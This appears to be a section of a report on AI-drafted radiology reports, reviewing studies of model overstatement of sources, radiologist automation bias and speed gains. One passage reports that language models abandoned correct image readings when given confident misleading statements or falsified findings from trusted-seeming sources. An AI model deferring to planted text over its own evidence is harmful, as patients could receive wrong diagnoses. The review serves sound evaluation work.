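A report can also cite the right source but overstate its findings. According to *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), standard prompts that ask a model whether a source supports a claim don't catch this reliably enough. Asking explicitly how strong a claim the source justifies helped but did not fully solve the problem. A radiology draft that turned "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would be a similar case.

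### Leading text

A checker that receives the image has independent evidence, but it may ignore that evidence if the text suggests an answer. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of ten models on 400 board-style questions. Adding a confident, expert-sounding but misleading statement reduced average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Each question had four options, so 14.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the models must have been following the suggestion. Warning them about bias, or giving an example of the mistake, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

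These were exam questions, but a draft that states "the heart is enlarged" is also a confident suggestion. The supposed source of the text may also matter. In a small test, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that whether AI agents gave up their own reading for a false finding depended on where the finding supposedly came from. It would probably be safer to have the second model read the image before it receives the draft or any retrieved reports, and then compare the two readings.

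### Radiologists who edit drafts

No published study seems to have given radiologists retrieval-guided drafts with known errors and counted how many they missed. The two physicians who assessed RG-MVR's retrieval-guided drafts listed mistakes but did not edit the drafts for signature. The studies below tested other AI drafts or simple AI suggestions, so they are only indirect evidence about retrieval.

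*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment. Three readers, one radiologist and two residents, wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard normal template or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting the findings from the original reports into a template. In half the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

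| | Normal template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Readers took 24% less time with the drafts than with the template. There were about 8 errors with the drafts and 11 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues also report no significant difference for drafts with inserted errors, but they don't say how many of those errors remained in the final reports. If about 15 of the 30 drafts contained inserted errors, there were at least that many errors to correct, so the readers must have corrected many of them unless the reviewing radiologist considered them minor.

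The conditions were favourable because half the drafts were based on a radiologist's report with no added errors, and no current system is that accurate. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether right or wrong, which would draw attention to a wrongly reported enlarged heart but not to an omitted effusion. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

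Results from everyday use are encouraging but don't measure how many errors radiologists miss. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) describes a Northwestern University study in which radiologists used AI drafts for ordinary X-rays and worked faster without a loss of clinical quality. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* reports a saving of over 63 hours. Radiologists later amended 0.14% of the reports written with the model, compared with 0.13% before its introduction, but they can amend only the errors that someone notices. A blinded review of 800 X-rays, half of them reported with AI, is better evidence on quality, but it compares finished reports and doesn't trace individual errors in the drafts.

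The same limitation applies to a much larger review that Aidoc released in November 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the review covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and the reviewers did not know which reports had used Aidoc's drafts. In a smaller test, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported that editable drafts cut the average time for a CT report from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, but did not evaluate diagnostic accuracy.

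Readers may also become less critical with practice. In a chest X-ray study covered in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds during the experiment, while the share of drafts that radiologists found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists grew more comfortable approving drafts without changes, although the researchers say this didn't necessarily affect accuracy. They may have become complacent, or they may have learned which drafts they could trust, and it's hard to tell which without known errors in the drafts.

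### Wrong suggestions and visible reasons

Experiments on mammograms (breast X-rays) do include known errors, and readers did much worse in them. The readers received a suggested rating or finding, not a draft report. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a simulated AI system that gave 27 radiologists the wrong category for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

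Omissions may be especially hard to catch. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A draft that leaves out the woman's effusion could have a similar effect, because nothing in the text points the physician to it.

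Not every study found that people defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

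Nobody seems to have tested whether showing radiologists the retrieved report helps them catch errors copied from it. Tests of other kinds of explanation give little reason to expect that it would. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were 61.7% accurate when shown systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9% accurate when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

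Showing physicians the retrieved report could work differently, because seeing that "enlarged heart" came from another patient's report would give them a specific reason to check the X-ray. But that report would also describe an effusion much like the woman's, which could make the false finding more believable.
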